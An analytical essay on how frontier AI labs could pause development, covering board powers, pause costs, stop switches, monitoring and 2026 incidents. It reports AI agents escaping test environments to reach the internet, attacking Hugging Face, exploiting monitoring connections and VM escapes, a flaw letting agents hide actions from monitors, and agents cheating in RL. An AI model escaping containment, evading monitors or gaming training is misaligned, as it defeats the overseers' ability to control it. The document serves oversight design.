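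According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss Amodei. The trust also has no known power to order a pause itself. If Amodei refused to slow down, the trustees would have to replace enough directors to change the board's mind, and the new board would then have to overrule or dismiss him. That could work over several weeks, but not if a model had to be stopped the same day.

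The seven founders have a separate source of power. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of them directs a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Four founders can therefore outvote all the outside investors combined. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

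The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither is an AI researcher, so they depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous. An employee who thought Amodei was wrong to continue would be appealing to a board chaired by his sister Daniela, the company's president. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires that committee to be independent, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board.

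This structure protects a slowdown that the founders want, because shareholders who dislike it can't outvote them. It gives much less protection if the founders don't want to slow down.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions under its safety framework. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and can appoint and remove its directors under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's thresholds would permit it. The terms don't make clear whether the committee could also stop a training run or prevent OpenAI's own engineers from using a model. At the time of the agreement, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so any Foundation directors who overruled the business's board would mostly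 have been reversing their own decisions.

A board's formal powers may not be enough. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how OpenAI's directors, after dismissing Altman in 2023, came under pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the company's staff, who held valuable shares. When Altman returned, two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. Although the dispute wasn't about a slowdown, a board that ordered one against the chief executive's wishes would face resistance from the same groups for the same reasons.

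Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. Demis Hassabis runs the lab and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, who could presumably order a slowdown or reverse one. The February 2025 version of Google's safety framework sent plans for handling dangerous capabilities to internal councils, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, for approval. It didn't name anyone who could stop a training run, or explain what would happen if a council and a chief executive disagreed. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of shareholder votes, but the framework gives them no role.

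### What a public benefit corporation may do

Anthropic and the for-profit arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's directors must balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders", the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. The directors are therefore allowed to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that they might.

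The law doesn't tell directors how much weight to give each interest. Directors who consider all three and decide to train at full speed have probably met their duty, as long as they are informed, have no personal conflict and make a decision that a sensible person could make. Shareholders with enough stock can sue over how the directors balanced the interests, and in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough, but people whom a model endangers can't sue on those grounds.

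Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion, and could defend a six-week pause as good for the business in the long run. The special status mainly helps when a pause is good for the public but bad for shareholders even in the long run. OpenAI's 2025 terms are stricter. They require its directors to consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security, though the directors still decide what the mission requires.

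### Stopping first and asking afterwards

A board is too slow for some emergencies. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that four of its models had reached real computer systems from a test environment mistakenly left connected to the internet. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to trigger an automatic pause if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic has a similar tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. At either company, a stop can take effect without an order from the chief executive.

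The alternative is to keep going until somebody approves a stop. Suppose three managers judge each alarm independently, and each is right 80% of the time. The table compares a rule that all three must approve a pause with a rule that the pause continues unless all three cancel it.

| Rule | Chance that a necessary pause goes ahead | Chance that a needless pause goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve the pause | 51% | 0.8% |
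| The pause continues unless all three cancel it | 99% | 49% |

If all three must approve a slowdown, the lab carries on through about half of the real emergencies. If the slowdown happens unless all three cancel it, the lab hardly ever carries on through a real emergency, but it also slows down for about half of the false alarms. Real managers talk to each other and listen to their boss, so their mistakes would tend to coincide, and the two rules would differ less than this.

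False alarms are cheap when the stop is short. An hour without any training or research computing costs the invented lab about $1.4 million. One false alarm every week would cost about $70 million a year, or 0.6% of its computing bill, if work restarted promptly each time. A needless six-week pause costs a thousand times as much as a needless hour, so the lab has good reason to have senior people examine the evidence before it turns a short stop into a long one.

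*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) combines the two approaches in its rules for a hypothetical project in which the American government builds AGI itself. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted immediately, with approval needed only from a designated point of contact. Senior staff would take turns in this post and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

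Whoever called the halt would then have to justify it, for example in a report to the internal compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours, and the board could resume training or extend the pause. Leaders could also start a halt, and the President could order one alone, perhaps because of a diplomatic crisis unknown to the technical staff.

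She took the idea partly from Toyota, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord that stops it. She acknowledges that a malicious employee could use this power to sabotage the project, but requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour would limit the damage. Her more cautious alternative lets staff request a pause, and the compliance or risk team must review the request quickly. That is safe only if the danger develops slowly enough for the review to finish in time.

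The proposal also sets checkpoints before and after pretraining, before internal deployment, and before the model gets access to more systems. At each one, the technical team would have to show the board that continuing was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. If a nine-member board needed six votes to continue, four members could stop the project, whereas a rule requiring six votes to stop would let four members keep it going.

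A company could adopt most of this proposal, although a government project that had absorbed its domestic rivals would lose less by stopping. The proposal doesn't say what happens if the senior people don't respond in time, and the company should settle that. If extending the halt requires their signature, the halt might lapse. It is safer to keep the run stopped until a named person signs an order to restart it.

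### Rehearsing the order

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests emergency drills modelled on those for CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The State Department holds exercises in which staff try to deliver a simulated warning in under ten minutes.

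A lab should rehearse a pause at an awkward time, such as a Sunday night before a product launch. In the exercise, a junior researcher gets an ambiguous but alarming test result and has to decide whether to call a halt. The point of contact doesn't answer, so the deputy has to act. The sales director then asks for an exception, and a senior researcher tries to restart the run without the required signature. Observers record how long the run takes to stop, whether anyone hesitates for fear of harming their career, and whether the unsigned restart fails. The directors should take part, because a board that has never discussed a pause may spend the first day of a real one arguing about its own powers.

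No lab is publicly known to have rehearsed a slowdown from the first alarm to the board's decision. In version 2.2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to develop procedures for pausing training and to run exercises to test its readiness, but no results appear to be public. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work in 2026, so both can stop part of their training when their leaders agree. A rehearsal would test what happens when those leaders disagree or can't be reached.

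### What Anthropic told its investors

A slowdown can cost a lab money by delaying revenue from its next model, leaving it paying for chips it isn't using, and driving away customers and staff. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, describes these risks in unusual detail. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the finance professor Jay Ritter as saying that companies commonly list a great many risks, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic intends to do.

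Anthropic disclosed in a filing that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of model weights and other intellectual property. The filing described a delay in starting, though NDTV's headline called it a halt to training. Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. It added that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals with looser safeguards, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports.

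Tech Trenches, a critical newsletter, takes this to be the same delay Amodei announced five weeks later. The length and timing fit, though the November announcement also gave alignment as a reason. It complains that Anthropic presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership on safety afterwards. But early disclosure is useful whatever the motive, because investors who knew a delay was possible when they bought shares will find it harder to claim the company misled them.

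**Delayed revenue.** Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, Yeni Şafak reports. An earlier draft of its prospectus said the company needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Customers can still use the existing models during a pretraining delay, so the delay reduces sales only months later, when those models are ageing and their replacement is late.

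Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", as thezvi notes. It would therefore owe the money even if it stopped training and left the computing idle, and Google owns a rival lab. Yeni Şafak puts Anthropic's total fixed commitments at $417 billion or more, while a New York Times tally that includes conditional agreements reaches $807 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

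Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. At that rate, it would owe about $4.3 billion over a six-week pause. But much of the capacity may serve customers, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay. Only part of its computing could therefore have stood idle.

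**Customers and staff.** Two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that many large customers have no long-term contract, so they could switch to a rival with a better model. Employees might leave if a slowdown interrupts their research or lowers the value of their shares, or if the lab won't slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

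Anthropic could easily pay for a short pause. At the end of June, it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. In the first half of the year, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers. Six weeks at that rate would cost about $2.1 billion, or 1.6% of its reserves, although its costs have risen since. A pause of several years would be much harder to pay for. Its reserves and the roughly $107 billion it raised when it listed would together cover less than 60% of its fixed commitments, and it would need revenue from competitive models to pay the rest.

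### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% when Amodei announced a six-week delay, closing at $106.45, up from $91.88 on the previous trading day. By one estimate, that added about $190 billion to the company's value. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to badly damage Anthropic, but it doesn't by itself show that they reward caution.

But index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless of the delay. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes that many funds copy, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) also mentions speculation about strong November revenue and reports of a coming announcement on encryption. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists the delay as negative news on a day when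 other news was good.

The shares had also been volatile. Anthropic sold them at $83 on 19 November, and they fell as low as $73.85 six days later. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* reports that they rose another 8.3% during trading on 3 December. Investors may already have allowed for a delay after reading about one in October. The price shows only that any harm they expected from the delay was too small to outweigh everything else affecting the shares that day.

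A fall in the share price would reduce the founders' own wealth. Amodei's holding of about 245 million shares, including some options, was worth roughly $26 billion at that day's close, so a 10% fall would cost him $2.6 billion on paper. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, so a fall should matter less to them personally, though it would also leave them less to give away.

### The invented lab's bill

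If the invented lab can put 80% of its training and research chips to other use during the six weeks, such as serving customers or safety research, only about $0.3 billion of its $1.4 billion computing bill goes to idle machines. The lab still pays the other $1.1 billion, but gets useful work from those chips. It should decide beforehand which uses qualify, because if the chips run experiments for the next model, the lab loses less money but also slows down less.

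Estimating the rest of the cost requires some guesses. Suppose the next model would raise the lab's revenue by 10%, or $400 million a month, and arrives six weeks late. Suppose also that customers who provide 1% of revenue leave for a year, and that 40 technical staff leave, at a cost of $5 million each, as guessed earlier. Finally, assume that preparation halves the losses of customers and staff.

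| Cost of a six-week pause | Without preparation | With preparation | What the lab can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle computing | $1,380 million | $280 million | Negotiate the right to defer, resell or reassign capacity |
| Delayed revenue | $550 million | $550 million | Very little, except keep improving existing models |
| Lost customers | $480 million | $240 million | Sign longer contracts and tell customers that delays are possible |
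| Departing staff | $200 million | $100 million | Tell recruits about the policy and plan interesting work for the pause |
| Total | $2,610 million | $1,170 million | |

Flexible computing contracts reduce the cost of a slowdown the most, but suppliers will charge more for them. Reselling capacity could defeat the purpose if a rival buys it to train its own model. A cash reserve lets the lab pay these costs without borrowing from people who might demand that it end the slowdown, though it doesn't reduce them.

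The guesses about customers could be badly wrong. If one customer that provides 10% of revenue left for a year, the lab would lose $4.8 billion, more than all the other costs together. A lab that depends on a few large buyers should worry more about losing one of them than about idle chips.

These figures also change how large a penalty is needed to make the lab's promise to slow down on its own believable. On the earlier scale, slowing down alone gained the lab 4 units of safety, or about $550 million. Without preparation, the lab's net loss from slowing down is now about $2.1 billion, so the penalty for breaking the promise must exceed that. With preparation, a penalty of a little over $600 million is enough, before counting the lead the lab gives up to rivals.

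## What to stop and how to stop it

When the order to pause for six weeks comes, the invented lab's engineers have to decide which jobs to end and which to leave running. On an ordinary day, the lab might be pretraining one model, running RL on three others and testing a fifth for hacking ability, while its engineers write code with a sixth and customers use a seventh. It would be very expensive to stop all of this, but the pause wouldn't reduce the danger if the engineers stopped the wrong jobs.

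OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. A lab planning a slowdown needs to divide research further, because pretraining, RL and testing carry different dangers. The times in the table are rough estimates for a lab that has prepared.

| What the lab stops | Danger it reduces | What keeps running | How quickly it can stop |
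|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A stronger model that staff can't control or thieves could steal | All existing models, including RL on them | At once before a run starts, within hours afterwards |
| RL | Agents that learn to cheat, or break out while they practise | Pretraining and the use of finished models | Minutes to hours |
| Risky tests | An accident during a test | Training and use of the same model | Minutes |
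| Internal deployment | Harm by agents inside the lab's own systems, and faster work on the next model | Training and customers' use | Minutes, if one system controls access |
| Release | Misuse by customers and criminals | Everything inside the lab | At once before release, perhaps days afterwards |

Pausing pretraining takes the longest to reduce danger. During pretraining a model only predicts text and has no tools, so it can do little harm until later. Because Anthropic postponed the start of its run, it had no half-trained model to manage. But if the alarm is about agents already breaking into servers, delaying the next model does not stop them.

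Stopping RL helps sooner, because agents use real tools during training. OpenAI regarded frontier RL runs and internal deployment as its riskiest work even before the Hugging Face attack.

The attack happened during a test. Halting risky tests prevents that kind of accident, but if training continues, the lab knows less and less about the model it is making. The lab may also disable its own trigger for slowing down, because the trigger depends on test results. A lab that halts tests of a model for more than a few days should therefore stop training that model too.

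Withdrawing a model from internal use slows research almost immediately. Engineers go back to the previous model, so they lose only some months of improvement in their AI tools. Withdrawing a model from customers takes longer, because some of them will have built products on it. If the lab has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model at all.

### Knowing what is running

A lab can't stop a job it doesn't know about. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all the training and inference (running a trained model) that used tools. A lab needs a list of every run and every agent. Each entry should give the model, the person responsible, the tools and networks it can use, the passwords it holds, where its latest state is saved, and who can end it.

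Staff will forget to update a list like this, so the systems that assign chips should generate it. The lab can then check the list by comparing it with the chips in use. If the invented lab's list covered 97% of its research computing, the missing 3% would be worth $30 million a month, enough to run many agents. Agents can start other agents, so each agent's entry should show what started it, and stopping an agent should also stop every agent it started.

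Engineers will hesitate to stop a run if they fear losing months of work. A saved state, or checkpoint, removes most of that fear. It contains the model's weights, the run's place in the data, and the records the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. If the lab saves a checkpoint every two hours and a run stops at a random moment, the lab loses an hour's work on average. In an orderly stop, the program finishes its current step and saves a checkpoint before stopping, so the lab loses almost nothing.

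RL is harder to stop cleanly because thousands of agents may be halfway through their tasks. The lab can throw away most of these attempts. But if one of them caused the alarm, engineers should freeze and copy its simulated computer before ending the attempt, or they will destroy the evidence. They should also budget for studying that evidence. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That is about three to 11 hours of the invented lab's research computing.

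The lab needs old checkpoints as well as new ones. If a model learned to cheat in March and staff noticed in May, restarting from the latest checkpoint would bring the cheating back. With a checkpoint from each month, staff could find out roughly when the cheating began and restart from before then.

### Somewhere safe to put the work

OpenAI sorted its work by how capable the model was and what it could access. In August it required the strictest security for anything involving Astra or its cyber models, and for all other work on cyberattacks. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and for any RL run or evaluation with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

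The hypothetical lab could use the same two questions to decide in advance which jobs to stop at each alarm. At a first alarm, it might stop every job in which a strong model can run code and reach the internet. If the alarm is confirmed, it might also stop jobs in which the model runs code on a sealed machine. Training a small model to predict text could usually continue.

Much of the work OpenAI stopped in July and August was waiting for safer environments. The company had to write stricter requirements, build environments that met them, and move the work there one job at a time. It prioritized safety and alignment work. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting.

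To see why the order matters, suppose the invented lab has 60 jobs to move and can move ten a week, so the last one restarts after six weeks. If the 15 safety jobs go first, they are all running again by the middle of the second week. If they go last, none restarts before the fifth week, and the lab spends most of its safety pause without safety research. If the lab had moved 40 of the 60 jobs before the alarm, moving the rest would take two weeks.

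A safe environment is hard to build, even for a company that is trying. OpenAI replaced live internet access with an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web on which agents could still learn to browse and search. It kept a few connections to outside services for logging, measurement and checking passwords. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI later had agents attack this environment, they gained some internet access through flaws in almost every one of those services. A model can therefore escape through the connections that staff use to monitor it, so the lab has to attack those connections in its own tests too.

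The agents must not be able to disable the stop switch. IT Brief UK describes a command run by an agent at OpenAI that would have ended every program it had permission to end on the machine if it hadn't timed out. If a monitor had been running there with the same permissions, the agent could have shut it down by accident.

### Half an hour to explain an alert

In OpenAI's monitoring system, small detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They pass doubtful cases to AI investigators, which use more compute to review the agent's actions, any visible reasoning and everything that led up to the alarm.

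The 30-minute rule applies when the monitors find a likely breach of an important security boundary and page the safety, security and research teams. It rightly requires the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

However, the pause depends on a person. OpenAI writes only that the teams are "expected to pause the activity", although *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) called the pause automatic. If everyone on those teams misses the page, the agents keep running. A lab can remove this weakness with a timer that freezes the activity after 30 minutes unless a named person has signed a statement that the alarm was false.

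The alert can take 30 minutes to go out, so even if everybody answers promptly, an hour may pass between the first sign of trouble and the stop. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 360 in that time, and 1,000 agents take 360,000. It is safer to cut the agents' network access and freeze them immediately, then use the half-hour to decide whether to let them continue.

The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose the invented lab runs 30,000 agents, as many as Anthropic had on its busiest platform, and the monitors wrongly flag each agent once every 1,000 hours. That makes 30 false alarms an hour. If each takes a person half an hour to clear, 15 people must be on duty at all times, which requires about 63 people working 40 hours a week. The lab has only 400 people working on safety and security, so it must either let AI clear most of the alarms or make the monitors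 less sensitive.

When OpenAI gave staff a model for long tasks, its monitor could pause a session and let the user decide whether to continue. According to IT Brief UK, the first version was deliberately cautious, and the company later adjusted it to interrupt people less. That may have been sensible, but a user with a deadline is a poor judge of whether an interruption was necessary. For serious alerts, somebody with no stake in finishing the task should decide whether the session continues.

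OpenAI estimates that all this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it covers. If the invented lab monitored $400 million of inference a month, it would pay about $80 million for the monitoring. The monitors can also miss some of what agents do. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

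### OpenAI's slowdowns in 2026

OpenAI stopped several different kinds of work during the year, some of them more than once.

| What OpenAI stopped | Began | Ended | What it left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model for long tasks | Before July | Limited access returned several weeks before OpenAI's July account | Other models |
| Tool-using inference in research clusters | July, right after the Hugging Face incident | Job by job | Inference that couldn't run code or reach the internet |
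| RL on the latest models meant for release | July or August | After two weeks | Smaller training runs, tests, other research and products |
| Its largest planned RL run | By 18 August | 28 August | The same |
| Astra and cyber work below the new security standard | August | Job by job | Work that already met the standard |
| Training, tests and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October | Security testing and, it seems, customers' use |

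The first of these, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), involved only a few staff, who were using a model that could work on difficult problems for a long time. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access, used the failures to build new tests and safeguards, and then gradually restored access. Because so few people had the model, suspending access was easy and the company lost little.

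The July stop was much less selective. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know which of its other jobs were unsafe, so it stopped frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then examined the jobs one by one. If it had already had a list of jobs sorted by risk, it could probably have restarted the harmless ones sooner.

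OpenAI next paused RL on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its training environments and tested them by attacking them. It also postponed its largest planned RL run and used smaller runs to check the model's behavior and the safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Meanwhile, the finding about Astra's hacking ability had led to the extra restrictions on that model, and Axios reports that OpenAI told the White House it planned to delay the release.

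Forlini called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. That seems right for training, though the company had already suspended a model's internal use. OpenAI continued smaller runs, other research and product work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but "neither is stopping".

The September pause was wider. A model in training had used a configuration error to reach the internet from its offline environment. In response, OpenAI said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" to OpenAI.

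OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, restarting RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. It announced the restart only on 23 October, so for three weeks the public could have believed that training was still on hold.

It is less clear whether the September pause stopped pretraining. OpenAI's wording may cover only training that uses tools, and its account of the restart mentions RL and inference. Pretraining uses no tools, so it could have continued throughout. Customers seem to have kept their access, since the inference that restarted was internal.

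OpenAI also deliberately kept some of its most dangerous capabilities in use during the pause. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes a company statement that teams of agents, powered by its most cyber-capable models, searched its research environments for weaknesses. They found unknown software flaws, ways to escape virtual machines, and a way to pass messages through the hardware. Human testers might have needed much longer to find these. But a lab that exempts such work from a pause is letting the models most capable of hacking practise escaping, so the work needs the lab's strongest containment and continuous human monitoring.

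Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

OpenAI can clearly stop large parts of its work, and it restarted much faster in September than in the summer, when it was still designing its new controls. But it waited until after each incident to decide what to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs pacing that others can predict and verify, instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. A published plan that linked each kind of alarm to a particular stop would at least have made OpenAI's decisions predictable.

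### A delay built into every model

A waiting period applies even when no incident has occurred. Under Anthropic's rule, staff must wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for capability research, but they may use it for safety work immediately. Under the law Amodei wants, a qualified agency could extend the wait beyond the standard 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

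Anthropic may lengthen its own wait later. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately working on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait makes little difference while models take months to build, but it would become a strict limit if AI made building them very fast.

If the wait lasts w days and the new model then takes b days to build its successor, the lab can complete 365/(w + b) cycles of self-improvement in a year.

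| Days to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 26 | 13 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Suppose each cycle makes the models 10% better on some scale, and building takes one day. In a year, a 14-day wait allows 24 cycles, which make the models almost ten times as good. A 60-day wait allows six cycles, which make them 1.8 times as good, and a 90-day wait allows four, which make them about 1.5 times as good. The legal version would therefore give people far more time to notice a problem before it passed to the next generation.

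Building may never become that fast. The talk summary *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* lists retraining models from scratch as one possible limit on a fully automated AI lab. But it concludes that none of the limits it lists is decisive, and that progress in AI software might speed up about tenfold. A waiting period would limit the speed of building even if nothing else did.

The table also overstates how much the wait delays the lab at present, because the lab can keep working with the old model. Suppose building the next model would take 60 days with the old model, and the new model works twice as fast. Without a wait, the lab would finish in 30 days using the new model. With a 14-day wait, the old model does the first 14 days of work and the new one does the remaining 46 days' worth in 23, for a total of 37 days, a week longer than without the wait. If the new model worked ten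 times as fast, the acceleration would be more dangerous and the wait would slow it more, lengthening the job from six days to about 19.

The limit works only if the lab knows when the waiting period starts. A model that the lab keeps improving with small amounts of RL may never have a clear last day of training. The lab could also claim that each version improves too little to advance the frontier. Ten 2% improvements compound to about 22%, so the rule should compare each new version with the last model that completed a waiting period, not with the previous week's version.

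Fourteen days may also be too short to learn what the model can do. The invented lab gives an outside team 30 days to test each new model against its trigger. Under Anthropic's rule, engineers could start using the model to develop its successor 16 days before the team had to report. The lab should wait until the tests are finished, and for at least 14 days.

### When safety research makes better models

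The exemption for safety work is hard to police, because much of that work also helps build more capable models. In August, OpenAI set out to improve the grading models used in RL to catch more cheating. An agent that can't cheat has to learn the real task, so better graders may also produce more capable agents. Security work has a similar effect. In September, OpenAI's hacking agents made its systems safer, which helped it resume training after 11 days.

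Results also spread. A safety researcher who spends two weeks with a new model may discover a better way to train agents and mention it to colleagues. Code that the model wrote for a monitoring tool may end up in a shared library that everybody uses. People under pressure to finish the next model will be tempted to describe their experiments as safety work, and some of those descriptions will be partly true.

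The lab can decide what to stop based on where the results will go. During the wait, its internal platform could accept requests to the new model only from projects on a list drawn up by people outside the capability teams. The lab would store code and data that the model produces separately, and keep them out of the next training run until the wait was over. Reviewers could read a random sample of requests to check that projects were doing what they claimed. These measures would not stop researchers from sharing what they learn in conversation.

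Restricting the new model to safety and security work can prevent most of the acceleration even if some of that work also helps to build the next model. Suppose the model makes each of the invented lab's 400 safety and security staff three times as productive, and a tenth of what they do helps to build the next model. That tenth equals the work of 120 people without the model. If the other 1,600 technical staff also had the model, they would do the work of 4,800. The rule fails only if a large share of those 1,600 can get their projects classed as safety, so controlling which projects are approved matters much more than preventing the occasional shared idea.

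### Keeping a model from customers

Anthropic's best-known restriction on a model did not affect its own research. In April 2026, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, saying the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. In November, it limited Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and released Fable 5.2 to the public. These dates come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the company's policy.

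Holding back a release is a good response to the danger Anthropic named, because trusted organisations can use the model to repair their software before criminals get access to the model. But holding back a release doesn't slow the lab's own research, and could speed it up if the lab gives its researchers the computing power that customers would have used.

Amodei said that by holding back the Mythos models, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic probably did lose some of its commercial lead, because rivals had time to release competing models. Its technical lead didn't necessarily shrink, since its staff had the models all along and rivals couldn't study the models' answers. The invented lab would lose about $800 million in revenue by holding its next model back for two months, compared with $550 million for a six-week delay in training,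 even though the training delay would slow the lab down more.

When the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, however, internal use may be riskier than release, because an agent that ignores its limits may do more damage inside a lab, where it can reach the training code and the weights, than through a customer's account. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra's release would therefore protect OpenAI's customers but not OpenAI. For a model like that, a lab should restrict internal use first and then decide about the release.

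In November, Anthropic did roughly the reverse of what it had done in April. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November but did not start pretraining their successor, which was due to begin that month. By the end of the month it had also paused general releases. Some critics said Anthropic had merely missed its schedule and was calling the delay restraint. Customers soon notice when a promised model doesn't appear, but few people outside Anthropic could have known whether a training run had begun.

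## Moving people and computing power to safety work

Pausing pretraining delays the invented lab's next model, but that model will have the same faults unless somebody uses the time to fix them. The engineers who would have run the training can do safety work only if they have a project, a supervisor, access to the right systems, enough computing power and time to learn. If the lab starts arranging all this only when the pause begins, the pause may end before the arrangements are finished.

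In September, Amodei wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Earlier that month, Adler told Fortune that companies needed to spend the extra time on serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

### Anthropic's spring reassignment

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives a first-hand account of moving staff to safety work. In early April, the security team decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough for well-resourced attackers to want it, and staff were using so many autonomous agents that the old access controls were no longer suitable. The security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

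About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Staff reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data. They also set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services check each other's identity, and retired old infrastructure. Much of this is ordinary software engineering, so product engineers could probably start quickly, whereas learning to study deception in models would have taken them far longer.

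The effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. When Claude models reached real computers from a contractor's test environment, Anthropic's internal security was not at fault. Teams could therefore meet their exit criteria while a serious weakness remained elsewhere. A lab should keep a few of the reassigned people on after the rest return, to look for problems nobody had listed.

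### A month without changes to training environments

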